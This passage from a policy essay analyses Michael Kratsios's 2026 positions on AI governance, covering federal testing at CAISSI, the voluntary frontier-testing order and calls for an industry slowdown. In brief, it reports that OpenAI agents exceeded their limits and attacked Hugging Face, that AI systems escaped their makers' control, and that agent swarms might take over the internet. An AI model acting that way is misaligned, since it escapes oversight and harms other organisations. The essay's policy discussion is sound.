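Kratsios and many of his critics fear the same outcome. He told the Security Council that improper use of AI can "reinforce systems of political control and social engineering". Bengio listed the concentration of power first among his three risks, but he expected it to come from AI itself, which could give a few companies, countries or individuals an economic, political or military advantage over everyone else. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power of those few countries and companies. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that AI's future can't be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

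They think weak rules can lead to centralised power. Kratsios's argument covers the power that regulation gives officials, but not the power that a lack of regulation leaves with whoever owns the best models.

National governments can also be the abusers. In Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026), Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at the human-rights group, said AI systems in India were serving "authoritarian practices" and "entrenching state and corporate control". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) lists uses that worried Amnesty, including predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty wants enforceable rules because it doesn't think voluntary pledges protect anyone. Kratsios answered the threat of tyranny by saying AI governance "must be local", but local control gives little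 protection to people whose own government is watching them. A UN regulator might not protect them either if their government helped run it.

### Does the administration centralise power itself?

Zoe Lofgren made the most direct countercharge at a House hearing in January 2026. She objected to Trump's order against state AI laws partly because it let the administration, rather than Congress or state legislatures, judge which state laws were too burdensome, according to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026). She quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who had said that an executive order can't preempt state legislation.

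Her second complaint was that the government was taking stakes in private companies. She said it had become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with nearly 10%, held stakes in rare-earth mining companies, and was negotiating similar deals with quantum-computing firms. She argued that earlier governments had done this only in wars or economic crises. She called the practice "socialism" and asked how it differed from what the Chinese state does.

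There is a real tension between Kratsios telling other countries that AI governance must be local and asking Congress to override many state AI laws. He could reply that "local" means national, and that one light federal rule would leave companies freer than fifty heavier state ones. Even if that is true, the federal government would hold more of the power. Its stake in Intel is harder to reconcile with his principles, because a large shareholder has more influence over a company than an official who receives its test reports.

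Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that two of the most capable American AI models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government.

Kratsios may still be right that centralised power is dangerous. But the state-law order and the Intel stake weaken his claim that safety leads to it, because the administration took both steps without appealing to AI safety. Governments can justify central power just as easily by citing economic competition or national security.

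### Voluntary cooperation and the question of motives

Despite the talk of total rejection, the United States endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with 91 countries and international organisations, after refusing to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Brookings noted that the declaration describes "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and thought the endorsement might show some openness to that kind of cooperation. The declaration was easy for Kratsios's side to accept because, as IAPS found, it did not mention frontier AI or its risks, unlike the declarations from the first two summits.

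The US government held this position as pressure for stronger rules grew. In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went to the UN to ask for global cooperation, and warned that humans could lose control of AI or that it could fall into the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei had already called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up.

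Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios used milder language at the Security Council that week. As paraphrased by the Russian state outlet RT in *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), he said that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause it or build new structures of global governance. He said the United States was taking steps to develop AI safely and was committed to dialogue, as long as it didn't turn into global control.

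It's harder to argue that bureaucrats are using safety as an excuse for control when the people asking for controls run the companies that would be subject to them. But those people may have their own motives. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

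Kratsios had interests too, since much of his New Delhi speech promoted American AI exports. *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticised the export strategy for putting dependence ahead of cooperation.

People's motives are a good reason to doubt their unsupported claims and to read their proposals closely, especially the parts about who would be in charge. But motives don't determine whether a risk is real. If a model can help an amateur build a weapon, it can do so whether the person warning about it is sincere, ambitious or selling a competing product. The way to find out is to have someone with no stake in the result test the model.

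## Who does Kratsios think should test or stop a dangerous model?

Kratsios wants government scientists to test AI models for dangerous abilities and existing regulators to make the rules for particular uses of AI. He is much less keen on letting officials hold a model back. In September 2026 he said a company worried about its own technology can simply stop developing it.

### Testing without a duty to test

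Kratsios supported testing before he took office. After his nomination hearing on 25 February 2025, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him in writing whether he backed standards and testing for the most advanced models. He said he generally did, "without imposing excessive regulatory burdens", according to the answers the committee published. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked how AI could be both innovative and secure while the administration removed regulatory barriers. Kratsios replied that he saw no "inherent tradeoff" between the two and would keep the security standards AI needs.

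He was vaguer about whether companies must test anything. When Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked if they had an obligation to check their algorithms for discrimination before deployment, Kratsios wrote that testing and evaluation were "key components of any AI strategy" and deferred the rest to the coming Action Plan. The guidance he promised Hickenlooper was "non-regulatory".

Kratsios's answer to Gary Peters of Michigan best shows where safety ranks among his priorities. Federal agencies keep inventories of how they use AI, and at the hearing Kratsios had talked about prioritising "high impact" uses rather than "high risk" ones. Peters asked how he would identify high-impact uses. Kratsios suggested looking at how many people a problem affects, how much good the tool could do, whether it is feasible, and whether it suits the agency's mission. He didn't include possible harm. An AI system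 that helps decide disability claims would probably count as high impact because it could help many people, and as high risk because its mistakes could hurt them.

### Rules by sector

Kratsios prefers sector-specific regulation to a general AI law, with the agency that already oversees a field making the rules for AI in that field. He told CSIS in July 2025 that Europeans think of AI regulation as one set of rules that covers everything. He wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to handle AI in medicine, and transport and financial regulators to handle it in their own industries. He pointed out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was regulating car safety before cars had much electronics, and that it learned as cars changed.

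Kratsios himself raised the objection that these agencies may not understand AI well enough to keep up. He answered that they do, and that industry experts should push them to get better. The car example lends this some support, because an agency that has studied crashes for decades knows what happens when brakes fail, whether the fault is mechanical or in the software.

But Kratsios does not oppose all rules. He told G7 technology ministers that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

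Sector rules work less well for a general-purpose model, which doesn't belong to any sector. The FDA can act when a company markets a model for diagnosing patients, but a model can do damage before anyone markets it for any use. 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Business Insider, says that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond the limits of their training and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. It's hard to say which sector's regulator should have prevented this. Biden's reporting rule at least covered this gap, because it applied to models above a certain size whatever people used them for.

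### Who runs the tests

Kratsios would fill the gap with testing. At CSIS he said experts at the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should handle the most dangerous subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He also wanted the Energy Department to build "testing harnesses", the software that runs a model through a set of tests.

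Apart from their expertise, government staff are useful for this because much of what they know about nuclear weapons is classified. A private company therefore often can't check whether its model's answer to a question about warheads is correct, but someone in a national laboratory can.

Kratsios gave NIST, the standards agency, the slower job of working out how to measure models. Two biologists questioning the same model may ask different things and reach different conclusions. A standard could set the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring method, so other people could repeat the test. He thought this would help ordinary businesses too. A bank could use a NIST test to check that a model wasn't leaking its customers' data.

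When he described these tests, Kratsios didn't say what should happen if a model failed one. Under his plan, if a laboratory found that a model gave a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, neither the laboratory nor NIST could stop the company from releasing the model.

### The federal testing centre

The federal testing centre that does much of this work has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration created it inside NIST as the AI Safety Institute, around the time Britain founded its own. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Kratsios said at CSIS that Biden's officials wanted it to evaluate diversity issues and "other related risks". His account omits NIST's work on dangerous capabilities.

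In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Kratsios approved, reasoning that a centre within a standards agency should concentrate on the science of measurement. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Although "safety" is no longer in the name, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes CAISSI as a unit that still evaluates advanced models for safety as well as capabilities.

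The centre is poorly equipped for that job, as the Associated Press found in November 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP story carried by ABC News, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

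Senators were already worried about NIST's staff in February 2025. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked Kratsios to oppose the firing of NIST's AI experts, and he replied that OSTP had no power over hiring at other agencies. But he told Brian Schatz of Hawaii that he would look into whether NIST had the expertise and resources it needed.

He has since become more directly responsible. On 12 October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had, six months earlier, invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the centre lost its director. According to the report, the White House now planned to bring over three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

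In the AP's slightly different account, two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to "an office of the White House". This may be the same arrangement, in which case the office is OSTP, Cairncross's office or both.

Critics of the move told the AP that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could win the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A tester with access to the President's advisers has a better chance of getting someone to act on a bad result. But Kratsios must also promote American AI abroad, and a damaging report on an American model would make that harder.

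Ending publication seems a bigger problem than changing the reporting line, even by Kratsios's own standards. The bank in his example can't rely on a test whose method and results it never sees. NHTSA, his model of a good regulator, publishes the data from its crash tests, as the AP pointed out. In 2025, Markey had asked him to commit to keeping another NIST programme independent, the one that tests facial-recognition software. Kratsios answered only that he looked forward to learning about NIST's work.

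### The return to frontier testing

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would give the government access to frontier models before their release. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited top AI executives and seemed ready to go ahead when it abruptly postponed the order.

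Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the government must consult.

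The order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, compared with 36 for Biden's. It deals mostly with cyberattacks. Its policy statement commits the government to working with companies to "harden" information systems against outside threats. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

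The developer first gives the government early access to the model for up to 30 days, and then gives access to trusted partners, who can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws will also be good at exploiting them, so defenders benefit from having it before attackers do.

| | Biden order, 2023 | Trump order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers above a compute threshold | Developers of frontier models that choose to |
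| What the government receives | Reports on training and security, plus the company's own test results | Up to 30 days' access to the model |
| When | During training and afterwards | Before trusted partners get the model |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No |

Trump's order disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) emphasises.

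In one way, Trump asked for more than Biden did. Biden's officials read companies' reports on their own tests, whereas Trump's officials can examine the model themselves, which gives them better evidence. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp reversal, and less than a year after Kratsios criticised Biden's approach to pre-deployment testing, his own administration was asking for such tests. But the order is consistent with what he told Cantwell in 2025, because companies can refuse if they find the process too burdensome.

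The main weakness of voluntary government testing is that the companies that expect their models to do badly have the most reason to refuse it. Refusing could embarrass a company that wants federal contracts, which will put some pressure on companies to agree, but nobody can be sure that it will be enough.

Trump gave officials until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework, and an official later said the administration had finalised it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Kratsios's clearest link to the framework is the testing centre, which Reuters says has a role in the pre-release tests. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration hadn't said how it would check on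 them, the AP reported.

In October, Senators Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked for more than that in a letter to Kratsios and Jay Clayton. Trump had just put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes the letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety. According to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, the senators asked for mandatory federal standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape the closed environments where developers try them out.

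### Can a worried company just stop?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in an essay early in September 2026. 凤凰网 reported that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him. He feared that within six to twelve months swarms of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed independent safety overseers inside the leading companies and stronger government regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay.

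Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Congress was in no hurry either, according to the headline of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks argued that safety was the developers' responsibility and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

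Kratsios replied on Fox News Sunday on 20 September. According to 凤凰网, he found it interesting that these companies talked about how frightened they were and perhaps wanted a pause. He said that if they really believed they were building something unsafe, or didn't want it out in the world, they could stop without anyone forcing them. Unlike Sacks's remark about panic, this argument works even if the danger is real.

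The usual reply is that a company that stops alone loses to its rivals and makes the world only a little safer. Suppose that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of one another. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them:

- If all five carry on, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.
- If one stops and the other four carry on, it is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%.
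- If all five slow down enough to halve their own risk, it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%.

The company that stopped gave up its whole business, but about four-fifths of the danger remains. The result could be even worse if its customers and researchers moved to more careless competitors. A shared slowdown does more good and requires each company to give up less, but each has a reason to cheat once the others slow down. So Amodei called for a slowdown across the leading companies, and people who agree with him want the government to enforce one.

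Kratsios still has a fair point about responsibility. A company that expects its product to help take over the internet within a year can't excuse itself by saying that someone else would have built it. Stopping would also hurt the company, which would make it a convincing sign that its leaders meant what they said. The heads of four leading developers had just agreed in public that there was a problem, so they could have tried to arrange a slowdown among themselves. American competition law makes that awkward, though, because regulators are suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products. The companies would probably have wanted at least the government's approval.

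Kratsios doesn't apply the same reasoning to medicine. A manufacturer that thinks its diagnostic software is dangerous can also stop without being forced, but he still wants the FDA to regulate the software.

On Fox he said the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. 凤凰网 doesn't say which tools he meant. One possible example is the 18-day loss of two American models in June 2026, which Rasser attributed to the government. If existing law lets officials do that, Kratsios is right that they already have some power to act. But companies would have trouble predicting when officials would step in, and he had criticised the Biden order for creating that kind of fear.

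Kratsios's best answer to the race argument is to talk to China. An American law can slow American companies, but Chinese developers would be free to carry on. Kratsios said on Fox that talking to China about AI was essential, and that the two countries could have a productive conversation about avoiding shared risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said much the same a few days earlier, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Such talks are consistent with Kratsios's opposition to global governance, because each government keeps authority over its own companies.

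Trump received Chinese President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. Analysts agreed afterwards that AI was a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on limits, each would want proof that the other's companies were complying. Washington could hardly provide it while American companies were free to refuse testing.
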